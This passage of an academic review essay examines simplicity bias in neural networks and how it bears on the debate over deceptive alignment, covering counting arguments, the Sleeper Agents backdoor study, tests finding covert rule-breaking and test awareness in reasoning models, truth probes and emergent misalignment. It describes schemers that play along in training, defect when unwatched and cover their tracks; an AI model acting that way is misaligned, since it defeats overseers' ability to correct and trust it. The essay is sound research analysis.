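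Even in the networks with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. However, the number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions can account for most of the total probability even if each one is very unlikely. In the networks with the stronger bias, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so the total probability was spread fairly evenly over different levels of complexity. In the networks with the weaker bias, the probability fell more slowly than the number of functions rose, and most random settings gave complex functions.

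So the statement that networks favour simple functions tells us little unless we also know how strongly they favour them.

### The role of the architecture

The strength of the bias depends on how the network is built. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated various networks with random weights on a grid of points and measured how rapidly their outputs varied and how well those outputs compressed. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or their weights larger. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised it.

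Width had no effect, which suggests that adding neurons doesn't by itself strengthen the simplicity bias in the random weights. This doesn't refute Hubinger's claim that larger models are simpler, because his claim concerned trained networks. But any extra simplicity in wide networks would have to come from something other than the bias in the random weights.

Teney and colleagues also tested untrained versions of GPT-2, an early language model. They gave the model random weights and one random token, let it generate 100 tokens, and repeated this 1,000 times for each variant of the architecture. The sequences were fairly compressible, and changing the activation function affected how compressible they were, much as in the smaller networks. But this experiment measured the complexity of the text that an untrained model generates, which is quite different from the complexity of the function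 that a trained model uses to predict text.

Evidence on simplicity bias in trained sequence models is mixed. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) reports that the same logical concepts are easier or harder to learn for both transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, so the order of difficulty doesn't just reflect one architecture's bias. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) cites six studies that evaluate the implicit simplicity bias of neural networks, and another, by Nikankin and others, as evidence of a lack of it. The paper itself tries to build a preference for short descriptions into a transformer's training objective instead of relying on the implicit bias.

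### When networks learn only the simplest feature

Most of this work treats simplicity bias as the reason networks generalize well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also do harm. (The first author is Harshay Shah, not the Rohin Shah who questioned Hubinger's argument.) They built datasets in which several features each predict the label but differ in complexity. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. A feature that puts positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other needs one piece, while a feature that arranges the two classes in five alternating bands needs four.

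Researchers shuffled one feature, or one group of features, at a time across the test examples to find out which features a trained network used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks learned the complex features perfectly well when the simple one was absent.

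"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" reports an experiment on images that each joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. The 0s were always paired with cars and the 1s with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard image networks relied on the digits and ignored the photographs, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

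In another test, the simple feature was noisy and predicted only 95% of labels, while every complex feature predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. This goes further than the CoinRun example, because here the networks ignored features that were better predictors.

These datasets are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier work relied on such data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature, and it offers one for networks with a single hidden layer. Simplicity bias can also cause harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that, even with balanced data, a model can do worse on one group than another because that group's examples are more complex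 for the model.

Teney and colleagues found that the architecture can change which feature a network learns. When a digit and a coloured band in the same image both predicted the label, networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour. Rescaling the inputs to some activation functions weakened the bias and made the networks better at using the digits, up to a point.

### Parity and the meaning of "simple"

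So far, "simple" has meant several different things. Two functions of seven inputs illustrate the differences. One copies the first input. The other, *parity*, gives 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | What makes a function simple | Copying the first input | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | A short rule specifies it | Simple | Simple |
| Frequency | Small changes to the input rarely change the output | Fairly simple | As complex as possible |
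| Norm | A network with small weights can compute it | Simple | More complex |
| Features used | It depends on few inputs | One input | All seven |
| Computation time | It takes few steps | One step | One pass through the inputs |
| Entropy | It gives nearly all inputs the same answer | As complex as possible | As complex as possible |

The last measure comes from *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), which proves that in infinitely wide networks the bias toward low entropy grows with the number of ReLU layers. Computation time and description length can also rank the same things differently. The trillionth digit of π has a short description but takes a lot of work to compute, while a large table of answers is fast to use but long to write down.

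Parity has a high frequency because changing any one input changes the answer. Teney and colleagues note that standard networks are known to struggle with parity, and they ran experiments on a related task. The inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether their sum, modulo M, fell in the lower part of the range. A smaller M makes the label alternate faster but hardly changes the length of the rule. A ReLU network learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the team tuned the scale of their activations. So a function with a short description can still be hard for a standard network to learn, and a different architecture can make it easier.

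Valle Pérez et al. and Teney et al. each found that their complexity measures correlated with one another across random networks. This is consistent with the parity example, because measures that agree on most of the functions random weights produce can still disagree on functions that random weights hardly ever produce. Description length isn't a neutral standard either. *Cognitive Thermometers* points out that moving to Kolmogorov complexity only shifts the arbitrary choice from the description language to the encoding of the objects.

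### Simple functions with little volume

Parity also illustrates a gap in the theory. The bound supports the claim that every function with large volume is simple, but not that every simple function has large volume.

A general *simplicity prior* must give little weight to each complex function and a reasonable amount to every simple one. If a learner's prior puts nearly all its weight on two functions, "always 0" and "always 1", every function with large volume is simple, but the learner would need a great deal of data to learn even to copy the first input. In the generalization bound from the first section, the guarantee for a function h depends on log 1/P(h). If P(h) is at least about 2^−K(h), any rule with a short description has a good guarantee. Without that lower limit, the guarantee for a short rule could be as weak as the one for a random table of answers.

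*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) compares the bound with Levin's coding theorem, which, unlike the bound, gives both upper and lower limits. Levin's theorem applies to a universal computer running random programs. A simple output has a short program, and coin flips produce a short program reasonably often. A network of fixed size can't run arbitrary programs, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

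Simple outputs with low probabilities are common in systems that aren't universal computers. Dingle and his coauthors give an example from RNA folding, where one folded shape is about 560 times as probable as another with the same estimated complexity, because the physics of RNA makes the rarer one hard to form. They also show that a random draw will usually give an output close to the bound. Ignoring an unknown constant, outputs at least ten bits below it account for at most about 0.2% of draws. But a particular simple output may still be far below the bound. An argument that training will probably produce a certain kind of model because that kind is simple, as in the debate over scheming, needs a lower limit on the model's volume, and the bound provides only an upper one.

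## Simplicity bias in the debate over deceptive alignment

Hubinger's 2019 posts only suggested that a simplicity bias might favour deceptive alignment. He argued for this at length in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the edited transcript of a talk he had given at Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere, where he called deception the default outcome of machine learning. His argument depends on the inductive biases of training. He acknowledged that researchers don't understand these very well, so he considered two accounts of how they might work and argued that deception is likely under both.

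### Three kinds of model with perfect scores

Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually train models on tasks so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. In CoinRun, they would keep moving the coin until no agent could succeed just by running to the right. Three kinds of model could then get perfect scores, and Hubinger explains them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, but follows it to stay out of hell.

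| Kind of model | Analogy | What the weights must specify | Extra reasoning at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Jesus | The whole training objective | None |
| Corrigibly aligned | Luther | A reliable way to find out what the designers want | A little |
| Deceptively aligned | Pascal | Any long-term goal | Working out that it should play along for now |

### Whether the course of training matters

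Hubinger's two accounts assume different degrees of what he calls *path dependence*. When path dependence is high, the final model depends on the order in which training develops its abilities and goals, while when it is low, similar training runs all end at essentially the same solution.

As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited a study in which many copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes performed very differently on other tasks. For low path dependence, he cited *grokking*, in which a network trained on arithmetic learns nothing general for a long time and then settles on an exactly correct algorithm. He also cited Mingard and colleagues' 2020 finding that SGD arrives at particular functions about as often as random sampling does. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

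These results conflict less than they seem to, because Mingard and colleagues compared networks only on ordinary test images, whereas the BERT models differed on tasks other than the one they had trained on. Training runs that agree on familiar inputs may well disagree on unfamiliar ones, so Mingard and colleagues' result gives little support to the claim that training would reliably produce the same goal.

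If path dependence is high, Hubinger's argument is about which kind of model training can reach most easily. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right. To make the model internally aligned, training would have to perfect these substitutes before the model learns that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because each improvement to a substitute helps less than the last, while learning about the world keeps helping.

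To make the model corrigibly aligned, training would have to replace the substitutes with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what its designers want. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That rule fails when a human raises the duckling, and each such exception requires further correction.

The change that leads to deception is much smaller, because training only has to turn "get coins in this episode" into "get coins for ever". A model that understands its training will then work out for itself that it should do what training rewards, and its score will immediately be as good as its knowledge allows. Its score then doesn't depend on which long-term goal it has, so training puts almost no pressure on the goal to change.

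Experiments such as CoinRun support the first step, in which models learn substitutes for the intended goal. But none of the results Hubinger cites show that gradient descent can easily lengthen a goal's time horizon.

David Wheaton, who put the chance that deceptive alignment emerges by default in transformative AI at under 1%, objected to this step in particular. He argued that gradient descent makes small changes that immediately lower the loss. If a model doesn't know that it is in training, a slightly longer-term goal won't improve its score. If its goals are short-term, a little more knowledge about training won't make it deceptive either. A slightly longer horizon isn't enough anyway, because pretending to be aligned is worthwhile only if the model's goal extends past the end of training.

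Wheaton also disagreed about the order of events. A pretrained language model already has concepts such as following instructions and respecting ethical limits, and fine-tuning can make these its goals before it has any long-term goal to protect.

The point about small changes is sound if long-term goals and knowledge of training are useful only for deception. However, Hubinger expects models to learn about their own situation because this helps them carry out tasks, and Carlsmith expects developers to train for long-term goals on purpose. Wheaton expected that too, though only after training on shorter tasks. So the main question is whether a model adopts the intended goal before it acquires a long-term one. Language models clearly represent the relevant concepts, but participants in the debate offer no measurements of when either kind of goal forms.

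### Simplicity against speed

If path dependence is low, the properties of the finished model matter more than how training reached it. Hubinger considers two such properties. Simplicity is how little code it takes to write down the model's algorithm, and speed is how little computation it takes to run it.

Hubinger divides a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models all need much the same world model and search procedure, so any difference in complexity has to come from the objective. An internally aligned model's objective gets more complex as the designers' wishes do. A corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer that picks out those wishes correctly in every situation. A deceptive model needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, however complicated the designers' wishes are. If those wishes are complicated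 enough, the deceptive model is the simplest of the three. By similar reasoning, he thought models trained only to predict text were less likely to be deceptive, because prediction is a simple objective.

A preference for speed favours the aligned models, since a deceptive model has to keep working out how to serve its real goal. But Hubinger doubted that developers could make much use of this. He pointed to a double-descent curve for translation models, in which the smallest network that fits the training data has the worst test loss. He took this to show that simplicity helps on real-world data and that a strong preference for speed makes models generalize badly.

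The curve is poor evidence for that conclusion. The smallest network that fits the data does the least computation, but it also has the fewest parameters, which makes it the simplest by one reasonable measure. The same curve could therefore be evidence against a simplicity bias. The peak also often disappears when training stops early, as the double-descent experiments showed.

A larger gap separates the experiments on simplicity bias from the claim about objectives. Those experiments measured the complexity of whole functions and didn't separate a network's goal from the rest of what it computes, so they don't show whether training favors simple goals. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that it does. A preference for simplicity helps a model make predictions because real-world patterns tend to be simple. But there is no true goal for a model to discover, so this explanation of the bias doesn't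 extend to goals.

### How much a schemer's goal could save

Someone in Hubinger's audience objected that a deceptive model must be more complex than an aligned one, because it needs a goal of its own as well as a model of the training process. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model needs more computation but is not more complex, because it can use its world model, which every capable model has anyway, to work out what its designers want whenever it needs to.

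This answers the objection, but it also undermines Hubinger's case. If every model already represents what the designers want, an aligned model can use that representation as its goal without storing it again. Carlsmith developed this point and tried to estimate how much simpler a schemer could be.

His first estimate favors the schemer because it ignores the world model. He supposes that a trillion-parameter model uses 1% of its parameters to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 of them. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters. Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

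The second estimate counts only the information needed to point to a concept the model already has. If the model has 2^50 concepts, it can give each one a unique 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, a schemer whose goal needed no label would save about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith presents this as an aid to intuition and warns that the details could be tricky.

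Whether saving 50 parameters matters depends on why training might favour simplicity. Carlsmith considers two possible reasons. The one he finds most convincing is that a simple goal might free parameters for other uses and so improve the model's score, in which case a saving of 50 parameters is negligible. The other is that training might favour simple models for their own sake. If every extra bit halves a model's probability, a model that needs 50 more bits is about 10^15 times less likely.

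Hubinger was thinking in the second way when he described alignment as some number of bits "underwater". He thought that modest measures might overcome 10 bits, while 10,000 might require a fundamental change in how developers train models. By that standard, 50 bits isn't so bad. Mingard and colleagues' 2025 experiments showed that the penalty per bit also varies between networks. If it took two bits instead of one to halve the probability, the disadvantage would fall from 10^15 to about 30 million. Nobody in this debate has measured the penalty for goals, so these figures show how much the disadvantage depends on it and aren't estimates of risk.

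Carlsmith has two further reasons to doubt the argument from simplicity. If training strongly favors simple goals and its path doesn't affect the result, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to its training. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. He also thinks the burden of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of its simpler goal. The schemer has to decide to play along, keep checking whether it could get away with defecting, and cover its tracks if it sabotages anything in the meantime. All of this might be easy for a very capable model, though, and Carlsmith has no measurement of the burden either.

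### Strict and hazy counting arguments

Carlsmith gives the most weight to an argument that doesn't depend on simplicity, which he calls the *strict counting argument*. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer that scores well has to want gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, making staples or increasing happiness. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers with high scores, and training will probably produce a schemer.

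Carlsmith doesn't accept the counting argument as it stands, because it treats every individual model as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate when all we know is that his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, knowing that ratio helps us very little. Even a huge imbalance doesn't show that training will produce a schemer. If there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, a hundred steps would be enough to overcome the imbalance. Large training runs have far more steps than that.

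He replaces it with a *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so we should take the possibility of scheming seriously unless we have a good reason to think training avoids them. He calls this version "unprincipled and informal" but says it is the one that moves him. It is hard to test because it doesn't specify how to count the ways or how much weight the count should have.

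### The same count applied to memorization

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always memorize their training data. There are far more ways to memorize than to generalize, because a network that generalizes has to give the right answers on new examples, while one that has only memorized can give any answers.

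Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions. Training on 992 problems leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit those problems perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong answers on nearly all other problems. The network nevertheless generalized to new problems.

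Ordinary training tends to find solutions that generalize, even though networks can also represent bad ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data while failing on other examples. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but under 53% test accuracy, where chance was 50%. Ordinary SGD on the same task reached a solution with 98.5% test accuracy, although bad solutions existed nearby.

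These results refute the assumption that SGD is equally likely to pick any function that fits the data. They are consistent with Mingard and colleagues' 2025 finding that a strong enough simplicity bias can offset the much greater number of complex functions.

Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

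The failure of one argument isn't enough to support that figure, but the post also offers some positive evidence. Networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly. A schemer, however, would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer supervised. This tendency is well documented, but researchers usually measure it on raw inputs. A capable model might represent "nobody is checking" as a single clear feature, in which case switching behaviour based on that feature could be quite simple. None of the evidence in the post measures how hard it would be for such a model to learn the switch.

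They also doubt that a model would have a separate goal to count. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and training shapes the behaviour directly. Carlsmith answered in the comments that people do have explicit goals that explain what they do, as when someone buys a flight because they want to go to New York. His 25% estimate already assumes a model that pursues goals in this sense, so it doesn't apply if training doesn't produce such models.

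### Functions, algorithms and parameter settings

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted algorithms instead of functions. He imagined a computer whose program is an endless string of random bits. If the first n bits determine what the program does, its probability is 2^−n, because the remaining bits can be anything.

Suppose a rule for drawing a straight line through the data takes 10 bits, while memorizing the data takes 20 bits, plus another 30 to specify the answers on new inputs. There are 2^30 ways to fill in those answers, but each complete program has a probability of 2^−50, so the memorizing programs have a combined probability of 2^−20. The straight line has a probability of 2^−10, about a thousand times as high, so algorithms that generalize are more probable under this way of counting.

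Hubinger argued that the same method can still favour deception. Suppose that the simplest aligned objective takes 20 bits to specify, that making a goal long-term takes 15, and that choosing a particular long-term goal takes another 30. Each deceptive objective then has a probability of 2^−45, far less than the 2^−20 of the aligned one. But any of the 2^30 long-term goals would lead to deception, so we add their probabilities. The total is 2^−15, 32 times the probability of the aligned objective.

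So the calculation avoids the absurd prediction about memorization. It favours deception only if making a goal long-term takes fewer bits than specifying an aligned goal, and Hubinger acknowledged that critics could dispute that premise. No experiment cited in the exchange measures either number of bits. Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger had considered only one non-deceptive objective, when there may be many goals that track reward closely and aren't long-term. Hubinger agreed that this complicated the calculation.

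Belrose and Pope saw no reason to expect reasoning about this idealized computer to apply to neural networks. Their objection is strong because a network of fixed size can't run arbitrary programs. Hubinger said he had used the idealized computer to expose a mistake in their reasoning, and that it wasn't his main reason for expecting deception. He also thought that networks' failure to overfit made deception more likely, since deception might be a simple strategy that fits a lot of data. In his view, a learner generalizes exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior. Sterkenburg and colleagues question this kind of link between simplicity and generalization.

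Hubinger said that for real networks, one should count parameter settings. Mingard and colleagues' 2020 results give this view some support. But Hubinger added that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to do this count for deception.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had seen a draft of Belrose and Pope's post, thought this admission badly weakened the argument. He agreed that volume in parameter space was the right measure, but thought that if nobody can estimate it for schemers, it can't be a reason to think schemers are likely. The informal counts in Hubinger's talk don't fit parameter space well either. Hubinger had said there was essentially only one Jesus, but many parameter settings compute the same function, if only because reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its output.

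Turner concluded that counting arguments provide roughly zero evidence that pretraining followed by human feedback will produce schemers. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate concerns goal-directed models trained on long real-world tasks, so the two disagree less about the danger than their conclusions might suggest.

### Whether the hazy argument survives

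Belrose and Pope thought their objection also defeated the hazy counting argument, since there are "lots of ways" to memorize too. Carlsmith disagreed, arguing that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained a large network, and that learning it doesn't happen is evidence about overfitting in particular. Similarly, if Bob plays golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn something about his taste in leisure, but not much about where he eats.

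Using the evidence about memorization as evidence against scheming would require identifying the property that SGD prefers and showing that schemers lack it. The most obvious candidate is simplicity, but the dispute is about whether schemers are simpler. Another candidate is consistent behavior across training data and new data, but a schemer is also consistent in one sense, because it pursues the same goal on both.

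Carlsmith is right that the memorization results don't directly show that training avoids schemers, but they weaken the hazy argument more than he allows. He takes the number of possible schemers seriously because we know little about SGD's biases. However, we now know that these biases can outweigh differences in number as large as the one in the addition example, so a large number of possible schemers is only slight evidence that training will produce one. The hazy argument still gives a reason to investigate scheming, but little reason to choose 25% over 1%.

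Carlsmith himself accepted that good evidence about SGD's biases could quickly outweigh a counting argument, and that if such evidence exists, examining it directly would be more productive.

### Tests on trained models

By 2024, Hubinger had also turned mainly to experiments. In the same exchange he cited *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which he and his colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. Hubinger reported that the deception disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones. Some models wrote out their reasoning, which became more deceptive when the researchers trained them on adversarial examples.

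Hubinger first said that the study disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. A critic objected that the researchers had introduced the deception themselves, and that deception that arose in pursuit of another goal might respond differently to training. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong but still considered the study the best evidence available. The study counts against the idea that inductive biases will remove deception once it exists, but it cannot show how often ordinary training would create it.

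In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for scheming, published tests of OpenAI's reasoning models. In the tests, the models sometimes acted covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Training against this behaviour made it much rarer but did not eliminate it. After the training, however, the models were also more likely to notice that they were being tested, and noticing this made them less likely to act covertly.

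Tests like these have largely, and rightly, replaced arguments from priors about how existing models behave. They can detect covert behaviour even if no one knows how simple a schemer's goal is or how many schemers there could be. But a model may act covertly to complete its current task, whereas a schemer in Carlsmith's sense does well in training to gain power later. The tests therefore don't directly measure the probability of scheming that he and his critics were debating.

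Such tests may also become less informative over time. In 2022, Hubinger predicted that staged opportunities to defect would expose some early deceptive models, then stop working as models got better at spotting the setups. He also expected that retraining a model that had been caught would mostly teach it to be more careful. If he is right, researchers will still need to know which goals training tends to produce, and they won't be able to find out from behavioural tests alone.

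## Implicit regularization and singular learning theory

Researchers can try to work out from the training algorithm which solution it will reach, instead of testing the finished model. In the simplest case, covered in the first section, SGD starting from zero on a linear model with squared error ends at the exact solution with the smallest norm. Theorists have a matching result for classification and another about the curvature of the loss. Alignment researchers have made some use of the classification result and almost none of the curvature result. They have put far more work into singular learning theory (SLT), a Bayesian theory in which the number of parameter settings that produce a solution affects how probable that solution is.

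### The maximum-margin solution

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression, which classifies an input x by the sign of w·x for some weight vector w. They assumed that the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some w gets every training example right. The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is w·x with its sign flipped for examples of the negative class. This loss gets closer to zero as m grows but never reaches it, so gradient descent makes w longer for ever. Only the direction of w affects the classifications, and Soudry and colleagues proved that

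w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps, ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example m ≥ 1, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ defines the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap between itself and the nearest examples. Nothing in the loss asks for a wide gap.

The result follows from how fast the loss flattens out. Each example pulls on w with a force of roughly e^(−m). Once w is long enough that one example has m = 10 and another m = 20, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of w, and these examples determine the maximum margin.

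Convergence is extremely slow. The distance to the final direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the distance reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total. The loss falls faster, like 1/t, so the boundary can keep improving long after the loss has become negligible. Soudry and colleagues also warn that other optimizers, such as the widely used Adam, have a different bias. For deep networks, their theorem covers only training a single layer, under restrictive conditions.

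Those conditions fit the *linear probe*, a common tool in alignment research. A researcher records a language model's internal activations on true and false statements, then trains logistic regression to tell them apart. The researcher hopes to find a direction that represents truth, which could reveal when a model asserts something it represents as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses Soudry and colleagues' theorem as a reason to distrust this method.

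Suppose true statements lie one unit to the right of the origin and false ones one unit to the left, and an unrelated feature also moves each statement up or down a 45° diagonal. The true and false statements then form two parallel diagonal lines. If the lines are long enough, the widest gap between them is perpendicular to the diagonal, so the maximum-margin direction is 45° away from the truth direction. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one cancels the unrelated feature and gives the truth direction.

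Marks and Tegmark built their probes from this difference in averages. On Llama 2 models, these probes classified statements about as accurately as other probes did, and intervening on the directions they found had more effect on the model's output. Their argument clearly relies on a theorem, but their experiments don't test the theorem's role, because a real probe trains for a limited time and may never get near the maximum-margin direction.

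Later researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. The comparison in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) includes a classifier chosen because it maximizes the margin, on the grounds that the aim is to find a plane separating true from false.

### Large steps and low curvature

The step size also affects where training ends up. Suppose the loss along some direction is ½Sx², where S is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with step size η turns x into (1 − ηS)x. If η = 0.01 and S = 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x jumps from side to side but shrinks. If S = 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1 and the jumps grow. The threshold is S = 2/η, which is 200 here. In a network, the relevant curvature is the *sharpness*, the largest curvature in any direction.

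Training can continue after the sharpness passes 2/η, even though one would expect it to fail. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an image transformer was trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. The sharpness rose until it crossed 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters began to oscillate and the loss went up. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillations died down. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered near 200 while the loss fell unevenly, a regime theorists call the *edge of stability*.

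The oscillations themselves reduce the sharpness. When the parameters are a distance x from the valley floor, the gradient has one term proportional to x and another proportional to x². The x term changes sign with each jump and averages out. The x² term always points towards higher sharpness, so gradient descent, which moves against the gradient, makes the valley a little less sharp with each jump.

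Cohen and colleagues average out the oscillations to get a smooth path, the *central flow*, which reduces the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. It accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures. Their derivation is informal, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies a regime in which the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent.

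All of this concerns training on the full dataset at every step. Simon and colleagues review experiments on SGD in which larger steps and smaller batches both pushed training harder towards low curvature. There is still no complete theory of the SGD case, or of how the altered path affects the final network.

None of the arguments about deceptive alignment in the previous section uses this result, and it's hard to see how they could. Curvature measures how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters, but it doesn't determine what the network computes. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it changes the curvature but not the function. To draw conclusions about goals from the edge of stability, someone would have to show, for example, that honest models tend to lie in flatter regions of the loss landscape than deceptive ones.

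### Why narrow misalignment is harder to learn

Alignment researchers have used the two quantities behind these results, parameter norm and robustness to small changes, more than the theorems themselves. In an early example, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) sought to explain grokking, the delayed switch to a general rule. They proposed that the network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, and defined a circuit's *efficiency* as how confident an answer it can produce for a given parameter norm. A penalty on large weights gradually shifts the network towards the more efficient circuit.

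A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, so it gets less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general rule's efficiency stays the same however many examples it covers. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted from this, and then confirmed, that a network that had learned the general rule would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on a small enough dataset. Near the critical size, they also found networks that improved late but only partially, in one case to 83% test accuracy. The successful predictions make this stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. But the preference for small norm in these experiments comes from an explicit penalty, so the results don't show that SGD has this preference by itself.

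Work on *emergent misalignment* uses "efficiency" in nearly the same sense. When developers fine-tune a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain, the model often becomes harmful in general. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why the model doesn't learn only the narrow task. (Edward Turner is not the Alex Turner who criticized counting arguments.) They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, then tried to produce one that gave bad advice only about medicine.

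| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changing on other subjects | Up to 65% | 0% |

Mixing in good advice failed because the model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with less than that it learned neither behaviour well. The penalty, which measured how far the model's predictions on non-medical questions moved from those of the original chat model, worked when it was strong enough. If it was too weak, the model could look perfectly behaved outside medicine yet become generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up what it had learned, because the general tendency was already present but too weak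 to notice.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three set-ups that trained different numbers of parameters. The smallest trained only a single vector added to the model's activations. They scaled each solution up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's lowest loss. They also added random noise to the learned parameters, and the narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level. Finally, they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, which reverted to the general one.

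The general model's lower loss surprised one commenter, who found it easy to believe that general malice was simpler than malice confined to medicine, but not that a generally malicious model would be better at giving bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others and sometimes gets this wrong. Even a few confident mistakes can raise the average loss a lot. Suppose the narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of examples and 0.001 on the rest, while the general model gives it 0.7 every time. The narrow model has the higher average probability, but its average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the general model.

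The commenter wasn't satisfied, because language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. The researchers hadn't yet tested the explanation. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under an instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a general change of personality may have been the shortest description of what the examples had in common.

The comparison shows that, for this model and dataset, the general solution does better than the narrow one on every measure that theorists would look at. The comparison is weaker as an explanation, because the narrow solution comes from training with an extra penalty. It isn't surprising that such a solution does worse on the medical loss alone or drifts once the penalty is removed. Also, because the general solution has both a smaller norm and a lower loss, the experiment can't show whether training would favor the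 smaller norm if the losses were equal.

The percentages also need some care, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that rates of emergent misalignment depend on the evaluation questions, the judge and the thresholds. Across eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. With response lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The comparison by Soligo and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it used matched solutions and looked at training loss as well as behaviour, but its results could still reflect peculiarities of its one main dataset.

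### Volume and degeneracy

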